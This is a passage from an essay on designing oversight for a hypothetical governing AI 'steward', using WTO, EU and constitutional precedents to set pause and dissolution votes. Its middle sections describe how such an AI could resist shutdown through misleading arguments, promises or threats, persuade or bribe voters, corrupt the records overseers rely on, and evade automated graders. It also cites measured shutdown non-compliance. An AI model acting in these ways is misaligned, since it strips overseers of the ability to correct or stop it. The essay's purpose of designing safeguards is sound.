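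On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. According to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), this was the 102nd time the group had made the proposal, and the United States again refused. It argued that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to. The United States had recently listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it also says that nobody has addressed its fundamental concerns.

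This is a substantive complaint, and the Biden administration did not lift the block that began under President Trump. But the United States also gains from the empty seats. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February the country appealed against a ruling on its own tax credits. As long as nobody can hear the appeal, the ruling does not become binding.

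So a rule for appointing judges let one country close a court, which it could not have done openly without everyone's consent. Similarly, if the members of a pause panel served fixed terms and every state had to approve their successors, one state could block appointments until the panel had too few people to order a pause. The founders could avoid this by letting members stay until they are replaced, or by choosing replacements by lot from a list approved in advance.

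The WTO uses the opposite default for its rulings. If no party appeals, a ruling is adopted automatically unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. Requests for a dispute panel combine the two defaults. One member can block the first request, as the United States did at the November meeting when Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs, but a second request at a later meeting succeeds unless every member opposes it. One country can therefore delay a case but can't prevent it. A designer who wants to give a single member some power over the steward's actions could copy this panel rule.

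Many WTO members have also agreed to use arbitration in place of the missing appeals. This restores appeals among those members but doesn't bind the United States. A similar workaround would be less useful if one state blocked a repair to the steward, because a steward with a faulty goal would probably affect everyone, including the states that wanted to fix it.

### Unanimity in the European Union

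The EU's 27 governments need unanimity for most foreign policy decisions. In September 2026 eleven of them, including France, Germany and Spain, asked the EU's foreign policy chief to explore more majority voting, Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) reports. In their letter, they supported seeking consensus but warned that the present approach could leave the EU with "legitimacy but no strength", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*.

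They also proposed changes that would keep unanimity in place. One is greater use of *constructive abstention*, in which a government lets the others go ahead without having to apply the decision itself. Another is to stop governments from linking foreign policy votes to unrelated disputes. The EU has also improvised. In December 2023 Hungary's prime minister left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine.

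The treaties already allow some foreign policy decisions to move to a *qualified majority*, normally 55 percent of governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population. But extending this to new areas requires unanimity, so any one of the sixteen governments that didn't sign the letter could block the change.

Sanctions also show how much the default matters. EU governments had to renew their main economic sanctions on Russia unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have released about €210 billion of frozen Russian central-bank money by refusing. In December 2025, over Hungary's objections, the EU moved the freeze to an emergency clause that needs only a qualified majority. This protected the freeze, but it also showed that a majority could get around a veto that a government had expected to keep.

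Majority voting doesn't end compromise. The EU Council, where governments vote on laws, often looks for consensus even where a majority would be enough. *A year of Council votes* (von Ondarza, 2026) examined 97 of its public votes from July 2025 to July 2026. In 52 of them every government voted in favour, and in another 19 some abstained but none voted against. These figures probably overstate agreement in general, since the Council usually waits to vote until governments have negotiated a deal. But in the other 26 votes at least one government voted against. Under unanimity those decisions would have failed, unless the others had offered the opposing governments enough to change their minds.

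### When everyone should have to agree

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the classic argument for unanimity in 1896. If a public project is worth more than it costs, the cost can be divided so that everyone is better off. People should therefore vote on a project together with the taxes that pay for it, and try different divisions until they find one that everyone accepts. If no division could benefit everyone, the project isn't worth its cost.

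Suppose three regions consider letting the steward build a flood barrier that costs 60.

| Region | Benefit | Net gain if each pays 20 | Net gain if they pay 35, 20 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Centre | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| South | 10 | −10 | 5 |

The south would reject equal shares but has a reason to accept the other division. Suppose instead that the benefits were 25 each for the north and centre and 0 for the south. With equal shares of the cost, the north and centre would each gain 5 and the south would lose 20. The north and centre could then outvote the south and approve a barrier that costs 60 and is worth only 50, which a unanimity rule would prevent.

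Wicksell saw two problems with this argument. One is that the south might hold out for a larger share because the others need its vote. In practice, Wicksell was willing to accept a very large majority instead of unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock later counted holding out for a larger share as part of their cost of reaching agreement. The other problem is that the starting point may be unfair. If someone holds property unjustly, it makes little sense to require their consent to give it back.

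Unanimity is therefore easiest to defend when a refusal leaves everyone in an acceptable position, people can compensate those who lose, and only a few parties have to agree. The original decision to put countries under a steward comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. If each country has to consent for itself, one that refuses can keep governing itself as before. But a country that stays outside might build a dangerous AI, so its refusal could harm the others.

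Unanimity is much less suitable for amending a steward that already governs. If the steward's rules deprive one region of water, the people there would need the consent of those who receive the extra water to change them. If its goals contain a dangerous mistake, a single holdout could demand almost anything in return for allowing the repair. A holdout is also more likely in a large assembly. If each of 600 members independently had a 99.9 percent chance of supporting a repair, the vote would be unanimous only 55 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it would be unanimous about once in 400 votes.

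A narrower rule keeps some of Wicksell's protection. Under the US Constitution, an amendment can't take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, but a single state can't veto other amendments. Similarly, an amendment to a steward's rules might need 400 votes and also the consent of any region it singles out for a special burden. The founders would have to define such burdens narrowly, because almost any change to a water policy leaves some region worse off. If a new power can be used in some regions and not others, as with running schools, a region could opt out. That wouldn't work for detecting epidemics, because a disease that spreads unnoticed in one region soon reaches the rest.

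The assembly would also need a rule about which proposals belong together. Wicksell's method requires a single vote on a project and its funding, since the south would accept the barrier only if it paid the smaller share. The Sejm's custom tied unrelated laws together, so an objection to one could void the rest. An amendment should therefore combine only parts that depend on one another. A flood barrier and the payments for it belong in one vote, but a failed vote on school hours in the same assembly should not affect the barrier.

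## How a steward could influence the people who vote

Even a steward that obeys every valid order could influence which orders people give. Foreign governments had to pay Polish deputies to use the liberum veto, but a steward might not need to pay anyone. It could talk to every voter at once, and it might run the services voters use to learn how well it governs.

### What each threshold exposes

To prevent or cause a pause, the steward has to win over as many panel members as it would have to bribe. If three of the twelve members can order a pause, it has to win over ten to be sure of preventing one but only three to cause one. To stay in office, it needs only 201 of the assembly's 600 members not to vote for dissolution.

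The steward would usually have to persuade far fewer than 201 members to block dissolution. If 420 members plan to vote for it, changing the minds of 21 is enough. Persuading those 21 to stay at home would also work, since absences count in the steward's favour.

The same high threshold makes it harder for a steward to gain more power. If adding a power takes 400 votes and 360 members are in favour, the steward has to win over another 40. A renewal vote also makes it harder for the steward to stay in place, since it needs 301 members to support it instead of 201 who don't oppose it.

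A steward might want to cause a pause because a false alarm could start a cooldown, and several false alarms could teach people to ignore the next alarm. A hostile state with its own AI might also try to provoke a pause before an attack.

### Why a capable agent might interfere

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers an AI agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Obeying the button satisfies only the first requirement. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that the other two conflict.

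In the first theorem, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone or change the chance that it is pressed. It makes a press less likely if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and more likely if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent prefers a higher chance of a better outcome and doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself.

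The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom be indifferent about the button. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can find between zero and five facts in either. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. The agent can therefore be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. This assumes that its preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

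Under the third theorem, more patient agents would sacrifice more to prevent a shutdown. An agent that would give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow would also give up 50 today to prevent a shutdown that would cost it the 101. A steward has to be very patient, because it plans flood defences and schools decades ahead.

A vote to pause or dissolve a steward serves as its shutdown button. Thornley lists misleading arguments, promises and threats among the ways an agent could keep people from pressing such a button. Engineers could train an agent to dislike these tactics, but Thornley doubts they could tell whether the dislike would extend to untested tactics or hold when an opportunity was unusually tempting. He has instead explored agents with incomplete preferences, which would violate one of the theorems' assumptions.

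In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that these results support fears of a catastrophe only with substantial further assumptions. For example, an agent's goals might include respect for what people want. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something foul that it found on a walk, but drops it when asked. A steward could similarly want to keep governing unless people ask it to stop. This is reassuring about whether a steward would obey, but less so about whether it would influence people's decision to ask, since an obedient dog may still learn to eat such things where its owner can't see.

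Thorstad also drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to shut it down. This seems right for a steward. If it discovers a mistake in its own goals, it should warn the panel, even though the warning will probably cause a pause.

In tests, most current models nearly always stop when asked, but some occasionally don't. Across 63,000 trials of seven models, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found non-compliance rates from almost zero to 11.7 percent, depending on the model and the task.

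### How persuasive AI already is

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the AI moved participants about 13 points towards its side. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done eight hours of paid research.

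The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their minds. Accuracy mattered much less, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

In an experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), conversations with AI also persuaded people more than a campaign video did. The conversations raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video.

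A panel member has to sign an order, and getting someone to act is different from changing their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Most of the effect was on people who already sympathised with the cause.

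The table applies the smaller of these effects to the panel, using the earlier model's error rates. It shows what happens if an AI makes every member 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in a safe week, or 12.8 points less likely to sign when the danger is real.

| Signatures needed | False alarms per review, normally | After persuasion to sign | Real dangers missed, normally | After persuasion not to sign |
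|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 36% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 15% | 0.17% | 2.5% |
| 9 | almost none | almost none | 51% | 83% |

With a threshold of three, persuading members to sign would cause a false alarm in about one review in three. The same amount of persuasion not to sign would hide only one real danger in 200. A low threshold therefore makes it much easier to cause a needless pause than to prevent a necessary one. Requiring a fourth signature helps, as it did against bribery, but leaves much of the problem unsolved.

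These figures are only a rough guide, because none of the experiments tested officials making real decisions. Signing a petition takes little effort, and a trained panel member who expects manipulation should be harder to influence than someone chatting in a paid survey. But a superintelligence would presumably argue better than the models in these studies, and members who already distrust the steward might be as easy to mobilise as the people who already sympathised with the petitions.

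Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the policy debates five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a steward that talks to people every day could renew the effect.

### Corrupted evidence

A steward that controls the records might not have to persuade anyone. Perez points out that the law on stopping machines has always relied on machines staying passive while people do the cheating. Volkswagen's managers and engineers, for example, were responsible for the cheating on its diesel emissions tests. But an AI agent can itself corrupt the evidence. During the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also tried to evade their automated grader.

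Suppose a fault in the steward's medicine orders is killing patients, and the steward also compiles the hospital statistics. If it attributes the deaths to a bad flu season, the panel has nothing to react to. If it hid half of all real dangers this way, the panel would miss between 44 and 50 percent of them whether a pause needed two, three or four signatures.

Perez wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence that a decision to stop depends on. That right helps little if the steward wrote the only records, so the panel would still need members with their own sources of information.

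### Independent information

Outside evidence also helps people judge an adviser. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that gave consistently right or consistently wrong advice. If they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the good adviser 67 percent of the time and the bad one 21 percent. If they never learned the answers, the bad adviser persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the good one 38 percent.

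People voting on dissolution would be closer to the second group, because nobody finds out how the world works without the steward until it is gone. Drills could supply some of the missing feedback. If the steward predicts that a hospital can't run without it for a week, people can test that prediction in one hospital.

Warnings also need a route that the steward doesn't control. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposal would also let worried staff raise concerns anonymously through a representative. A steward's founders could route both kinds of report to the panel and to oversight committees like Ackerman's, over equipment that people run themselves.

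### Isolation and secret ballots

Panel members could avoid contact with the steward while on duty, like the person who carries out a halt in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan. Since persuasion fades, they could also avoid it for several months before their term. But isolation makes them dependent on whoever briefs them, and the briefers may have talked to the steward themselves. Isolation is also impractical for a whole electorate, though a group of twelve could perhaps live without talking to the system that runs their hospitals and their children's schools.

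A secret ballot protects voters from promises and threats. The steward can't reward a town for its delegate's vote if it doesn't know how the delegate voted, although a system that knows people well might guess. Secrecy doesn't protect voters from persuasion, and for the panel it also rules out public signatures, which make bribery easier to punish. One compromise is to hide the names from the steward but give them to a court. The steward would still need proof that enough members had signed, and cryptographers have designed signatures that can prove this without revealing who signed.

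### Limits on what the steward may say

The founders could ban private conversations about a coming vote and allow the steward one written statement, sent to everyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study, found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single written message, so the ban would remove roughly a third of the effect. A single public statement would also let opponents check and answer every claim. The same study found that 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month, so a month's silence before the vote might remove more than half of the remaining effect.

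Slowing the steward down would help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI in the policy debates to human message lengths and typing speeds, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. But it still matched them, and they were among the best in the world.

The steward could influence voters through its actions, which rules about speech don't cover. It could deliver extra medicine or finish a popular railway the week before a vote, much as governments time tax cuts before elections. Fixing its delivery and construction schedules before anyone calls a vote would make such timing easier to notice.

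### Advisers from different makers

Voters could ask other AI systems to check the steward's claims. Using systems from several makers reduces the chance that they all share a hidden fault, but they may still make the same mistakes. They would also probably be less capable than the steward, and the founders would have to keep them running even though the steward's job may include suppressing rival AI.

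The steward might also persuade the advisers. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that AI systems tended to follow senior doctors even when the doctors were wrong, and that describing a doctor's past record as perfect increased persuasion by about 9 percent. A steward that had governed well for thirty years would have a very impressive record. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models differ in how easily arguments sway their legal decisions, so the founders should test candidates for this before appointing them.

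It seems safer to ask the advisers narrow questions, such as whether the medicine figures match the hospitals' own counts, than to ask them how to vote. Chen and colleagues found that some developers' models are more persuasive than others, so voters who asked for recommendations might follow the most persuasive adviser instead of the most accurate one.

### The case for hearing the steward

All these restrictions have a drawback if the steward is well aligned. Suppose it knows that a dam above a city will fail unless someone adjusts the gates every day, and that no living engineer has done the job. An assembly that silences the steward might vote for dissolution without learning this, and people could drown.

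A silent steward would also leave the debate to human campaigners, who may mislead voters and have AI systems of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed if it is more accurate than the persuasion it replaces. In the policy debates, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, AI advice leaned towards what each person already favoured, but on average it made their choices less polarised.

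The steward's opinion that it should stay in office is weak evidence, because a dangerous steward would probably say the same. Its claim about the dam is much more useful, because engineers can inspect the gates. An admission of its own mistakes also deserves attention, although a steward that wanted to provoke a pause might invent one.

A designer could treat the steward as an expert witness. It would answer written questions from both sides, everyone would see the answers, and independent engineers would have time to check them before the vote. It would also have a permanent duty to report dangers and its own faults, even during a period of silence.

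In an emergency, the panel may have no time to check anything. It could ask the steward what a halt would endanger, but a steward that wanted to avoid the halt could exaggerate the dangers. Members would therefore need a list of dangers that people had already tested in drills.

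## Getting from a pause to a dissolution vote

A pause panel can halt the steward within an hour, but an assembly of 600 may need months to decide whether to keep it. Several things can go wrong during that time. The pause may run out while members are still reading the evidence, so the steward resumes before anyone has debated its future. Members may vote too soon, while people are still frightened. A majority may want dissolution but fall short of two thirds, in which case the steward resumes even though most members voted to dissolve it. The motion may also pass before anyone is ready to take over running the hospitals.

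It is hard to fix all of these problems at once. More time lets a panic fade and engineers prepare a replacement, but it also prolongs the pause, which does its own harm. A fixed deadline helps anyone who can stall. In Guyana, a constitutional amendment lapses unless it passes within six months. Tsebelis (2025), in *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, describes one against discrimination over sexual orientation that the legislature unanimously supported. Under pressure from Christian groups, the president refused to ratify it, and the six months ran out.

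Three rules found in constitutions might help: requiring a second vote after a waiting period, letting legislators remove a government only by choosing the next one, and banning constitutional amendments during emergencies.

### Voting twice

Some countries require the legislature to pass an amendment twice, usually about three months apart. Böckenförde (2017) writes in *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* that the delay is meant to prevent haste and allow public debate. Other countries require an election between the two votes.

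Nevada offers some evidence on what a second vote does. Voters there must approve a citizen-proposed constitutional amendment at two general elections in a row. Ballotpedia's *Voters in Nevada must approve Question 6, related to abortion* counts 17 amendments that had reached a second vote by 2024, of which 13 passed again and four failed. The "yes" share fell by 8.7 percentage points on average. A proposal on energy regulation won 72.4 percent in 2016 and 33.0 percent in 2018. Two more amendments passed their second vote in November 2026, bringing the total to 15 of 19. One protects access to abortion and won nearly two thirds of the vote, according to WORLD's *Nevada voters cement abortion access into state constitution* (2026). The other requires voters to prove their identity, as Note (2026) reports in *Nevada voters approve restrictive ID measure*.

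Part of the average fall is probably chance, since a proposal gets a second vote only if it did well in the first. Still, if support for dissolving a steward fell by 8.7 points, a motion would need about 452 votes the first time to keep 400 the second. A two-thirds rule would then, in practice, require about three-quarters support in the first vote. The fall would probably be smaller in an assembly that votes again after 60 days, because Nevada's voters had two years to hear from opponents. Tsebelis thinks repeat votes in the same parliament make an amendment only slightly harder to pass.

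A waiting period prevents a panicked decision only if the panic fades in time. Suppose an accident raises support for dissolution from 55 to 75 percent, and the extra support halves every h days. After 60 days, support is

55 + 20 × (1/2)^(60/h) percent

which is below two thirds only if h is less than about 77 days. Some surges last much longer. President George W. Bush's approval reached 90 percent after the attacks of September 2001, as Albert and Roznai recall in *Emergency Unamendability*, and it was still above 80 percent at the end of the year. A 60-day wait would have made little difference.

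An election between the votes is a stronger check. In 1965 the Belgian parliament took the first of two votes on reforms to ease tension between French and Dutch speakers. The governing coalition lost its supermajority in the election that followed, a party opposed to the reforms joined the government, and the second vote never took place. Belgium didn't adopt the reforms until 1970. But an election would be hard to organize during a pause, especially if it disrupted trains and telephones.

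Politicians also find ways around these delays. After the 2010 election, the Belgian parliament gave itself a one-off exemption from the intervening election for a long list of articles. Luxembourg's parliament used to declare before every scheduled election that it intended to revise the constitution, whether or not it had plans to, so the first vote became a formality. Luxembourg has since dropped the election requirement and now requires two votes at least three months apart, though 16 members or 25,000 voters can replace the second vote with a referendum. An assembly could also make the first vote to dissolve a steward a formality by passing it every January as a precaution, which would leave only one real vote in a crisis. To prevent this, the first vote should lapse after a few months.

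Several countries let a larger majority skip the wait. The table gives four of Böckenförde's examples.

| Country | Majority needed with a wait | Majority needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Two thirds, twice, two to five months apart | Three quarters |
| Estonia | Three fifths in the second vote, after an election | Four fifths, in urgent cases |
| Finland | Two thirds in the second vote, after an election | Five sixths |
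| Portugal | Two thirds, at least five years after the last amendment | Four fifths |

This seems a poor rule for dissolution. The largest majorities may come from the kind of panic that the wait is meant to guard against. There is also little need for a shortcut, because the steward is already off during a pause. A shortcut makes more sense for an urgent repair, such as correcting a fault in the steward's rules so that it can safely restart.

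Voting twice during one long pause also lets members see how well people manage without the steward before they vote the second time. The trial may mislead them, though. Hospitals could look better than they are while they use up their stocks, or worse because their staff are still learning.

### Naming a successor

In the Weimar Republic, parties on the far left and far right could together bring down a German government, although they would never have formed one together. Since 1949 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, has been able to remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, in what is called a *constructive vote of no confidence*. This takes a majority of all its members, and at least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote. Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson argue in *Government Termination and Government Stability* that having to agree on an alternative makes a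 government harder to overthrow and so favours stability. The Bundestag has removed a chancellor this way only once, in 1982, though Germany's settled party system may have contributed as much to its stable governments.

If the rule applied to a steward, the assembly could not dissolve it before working out who else could balance the power grid. Members would also have to compare the steward with a real alternative rather than an imaginary one.

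The main objection is that opponents of the steward may want different things. If 420 members want it gone, 240 may want to restore national governments while 180 want a different AI. Neither plan has the 400 votes it needs, so the steward stays. The rule also rewards a steward for making itself indispensable. If it has done all the engineering for thirty years, nobody else can do it, and its opponents have no successor to name.

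A successor named in a vote may not be ready to govern. In 2018 the Spanish parliament used a constructive vote to make Pedro Sánchez prime minister, although his party held only 84 of the 350 seats. Parliament rejected his budget the next February, and he had to call an early election. A steward's successor might be even less ready, because it might have to build the kind of working civil service that a new prime minister inherits.

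The Times of Israel's *How constructive no-confidence votes could lead to government's replacement* explains that, besides naming a new prime minister, a no-confidence motion in Israel must set out the proposed government's guidelines, its members and their portfolios, with the prospective prime minister's signature and every minister's consent. The equivalent for dissolving a steward would be a list of who will run each core service, with their consent and the results of recent drills. But someone has to judge whether those results are good enough, and a board that favoured the steward could keep finding faults. It seems safer to publish the results and let the assembly judge them.

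The assembly could also choose between plans before it votes on dissolution. All 600 members would vote, with a run-off between the two most popular plans, so one plan would always win. Members would then know which plan they were comparing with the steward. Some supporters of the losing plan might decide to keep the steward, but it is better to find that out before dissolution than afterwards.

Germany can hold an early election when parliament neither supports the chancellor nor agrees on a replacement. According to the constitutional text published by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the official who oversees federal elections, a chancellor who loses a vote of confidence can ask the president to dissolve the Bundestag within 21 days. The power to dissolve it lapses if members elect a new chancellor first. A deadlocked assembly could similarly face an election, although the steward would need to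 be in at least its reduced mode during the campaign.

### Banning amendments during a pause

Albert and Roznai ask whether constitutions should forbid their own amendment during an emergency. They think an amendment limiting the legal rights of terrorism suspects could well have passed in the months after the September 2001 attacks, even though the US Constitution is extremely hard to amend. A ban would have prevented that, but it could also have prevented an amendment that the country needed for its response to the attacks.

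Many constitutions contain such a ban. Böckenförde explains that officials might otherwise exploit public fear to gain power at a time when their opponents can't easily organize. Cambodia and Estonia have a ban, as does Spain, according to Horváth's *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (2025). Estonia also has the four-fifths route for urgent amendments, so its drafters evidently thought a change could be urgent without a state of emergency.

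A ban on amendments during a pause would stop a frightened assembly from making the interim government permanent or lowering the threshold for dissolution to 301. But it could also protect the steward when it has clearly failed. Fixing a fault in the steward's goals requires an amendment, so people would have to restart the faulty steward before they could repair it. If the ban also covered dissolution, they would have to restart the steward before they could dissolve it.

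Barring members from voting on dissolution during a pause would also give the steward's allies a way to avoid a vote. Three friendly panel members could order a pause the evening before the vote.

A pause gives power to the interim government, so a narrower ban seems better. While the steward is off, the assembly could repair it, narrow its powers or vote on dissolution, but could not widen the steward's powers, change any threshold or give the interim government powers that outlast the pause. Even this ban could block a repair that requires a new power, such as access to hospital records whose contents the steward had been guessing. The assembly could grant that power for a few months and confirm it later.

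### One complete rule

The rule below combines a short pause, two extensions and a double vote. Its numbers are illustrative. As recommended earlier, the steward restarts by default whenever a deadline passes without a decision.

| Decision | Votes needed | Effect | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 of the panel's 12 | Steward is off until day 3 | Steward keeps running |
| First extension | 8 of the panel's 12 | Steward stays off until day 33 | Steward restarts on day 3 |
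| Second extension | 301 of the assembly's 600 | Steward stays off until day 123 | Steward restarts on day 33 |
| Dissolution | 400 of 600, twice, at least 60 days apart | Steward's authority ends | Steward restarts on day 123 |

The longest possible pause is 3 + 30 + 90 = 123 days. Dissolution votes on days 45 and 105 fit within it, with 18 days to spare. The first vote must happen by day 63, or the steward will restart before members can vote again.

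### A fast failure

The steward starts sending hospitals the wrong doses of a heart drug, and hundreds of people die within hours. Three panel members sign that afternoon, and the steward halts.

The panel then has three days to collect eight signatures. In the earlier model, each member recognizes a real danger 70 percent of the time. If three days of investigation don't improve that rate, fewer than eight members sign in 28 percent of real dangers, and the steward restarts by default with the fault still in it. If the hospital figures raise each member's chance of signing to 95 percent, the risk falls to about one in 5,000. Requiring eight signatures instead of three also helps an attacker, who can end the pause on day 3 by controlling only five members. The rule would be safer if a standing committee of the assembly could extend the pause by a week when the panel falls short.

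Suppose the panel does extend it, and the assembly adds its 90 days. The drug fault has a deeper cause, which investigators understand only on day 80. That day, 450 members vote to dissolve the steward. They can't vote again until day 140, but the steward restarts on day 123. For 17 days, a system that three quarters of the assembly want to abolish would be running the hospitals again.

The best change is to let a first vote of 400 keep the steward off until the second vote, which would have to follow within, say, 75 days. Since this takes as many votes as dissolution, a smaller group couldn't use it to keep the steward off.

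### A false alarm that disrupts hospitals

Three panel members believe a forged report that the steward is hiding deaths in a drug trial. They order a full halt, deliveries stop, and hospitals with little stock cancel operations the next morning. By that evening, investigators have exposed the forgery.

Under the rule as written, nobody can end the pause early, so the hospitals have to wait until day 3, when the steward restarts by default. Allowing eight of the 12 members to cancel a pause would save two days. The panel could have avoided most of the harm by halting only the drug trial, so the rule should also require members to explain why a partial pause would not be enough.

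A more convincing forgery could do far more damage. Suppose, as before, that in one safe week in a hundred, members receive a false report as persuasive as a report of real danger. If three days of checking don't show that it's false, at least eight members sign the extension 72 percent of the time. A needless 33-day pause would then happen about once every two years and eight months. Hospitals with ten days' stock would run out long before the pause ended.

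The assembly can't help them, because the rule only lets it lengthen a pause. The assembly should be able to cancel a pause by simple majority after the first few days. Medicine deliveries should also continue in the steward's reduced mode after day 3, unless the panel has a specific reason to suspect them.

Otherwise, the false alarm could start a campaign for dissolution. Opponents of the steward could cite the deaths as proof that people depend on it too much, while its supporters could cite them to show how much people need it. The 60-day wait would give investigators time to establish that the pause caused the deaths.

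### Sixty percent in both votes

This time the alarm exposes a real but disputed problem. The steward has been moving water and investment away from regions that it expects to lose population. On day 45, 360 members vote to dissolve it, 40 short of the threshold. A second vote on day 105 has the same result. The 240 members who want to keep the steward are enough to block dissolution, and on day 123 it regains all its powers by default.

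That outcome follows from requiring a two-thirds vote, but it may not be stable. The officials who have run the water system for four months might refuse to hand it back to a steward that most of the assembly has rejected twice.

One intermediate outcome is to reduce the steward's powers. Under the thresholds suggested earlier, 360 votes can remove a power permanently, so the same majority could take water and investment away from the steward and leave it the power grid. Another is to set a fixed end date. The 360 members could decide that the steward's authority will expire in five years unless 301 members vote to renew it. This lets 360 members begin a dissolution, but they succeed only if the steward fails to win back a majority within five years.

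A referendum is a third possibility. In Italy, voters can demand one on an amendment that has passed with less than two thirds in parliament. In Estonia, three fifths of parliament, the equivalent of 360 votes here, can send an amendment to a referendum that needs only a simple majority. If voters think like their representatives, a rule like Estonia's would in effect reduce the threshold for dissolution from 400 to 360. Also requiring support in most regions would raise the threshold again, but could cause resentment. In 1977, 62 percent of Australian voters supported an amendment on election dates, but it failed because only three of the six states had a majority in favour.

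The fixed end date seems the best of these options because it lets a lasting majority prevail, but not a brief one. The assembly should vote on it only after a dissolution vote has failed. Even so, some members may vote against dissolution because they expect a vote on the end date to follow, so adding this option could make the 400 votes for dissolution harder to reach.

### Two thirds with no successor ready

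In the last case, 410 members vote for dissolution on day 45 and 405 on day 105. About half of them want national governments to take over, and the others want a new AI with fewer powers. Meanwhile, the interim government has kept hospitals open by using up reserves and has postponed maintenance on the flood defences.

As written, the rule ends the steward's authority on day 105. The default never applies, and the interim government continues with shrinking stocks and no agreed end. If the rule required a successor, as in Germany, the 405 votes would have no effect and the steward would restart on day 123. The first result could kill many people, while under the second, a third of the assembly would get its way because the rest can't agree on a plan.

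Britain faced a similar problem when it left the European Union. Voters chose to leave in a 2016 referendum, and the treaty set a two-year deadline once the government gave notice. In March 2019 members of Parliament voted on eight alternatives and rejected them all. Britain needed three extensions and left in January 2020. Parliament did not agree by the original deadline, but the decision to leave stood. The existing arrangements stayed in force during the delay, and people might not accept that if they thought the steward was dangerous.

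A better rule would make the vote on day 105 final but let the assembly decide when it takes effect, up to perhaps 18 months later. Until then, the steward would run in its reduced mode and hand over one service at a time, as each new operator passed a drill. Any extension should need 400 votes; otherwise, the steward's supporters could delay its end indefinitely. The founders should also name a default successor for each service, such as the national health ministries for hospitals, to take over on the final date if the assembly still hasn't chosen one.

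If investigators have found that the steward's goals are dangerous, even the reduced mode may be too risky. The successors of last resort would then have to take over on day 105, even if they weren't ready. They would do much better if the founders had paid them to rehearse since the steward's first year.
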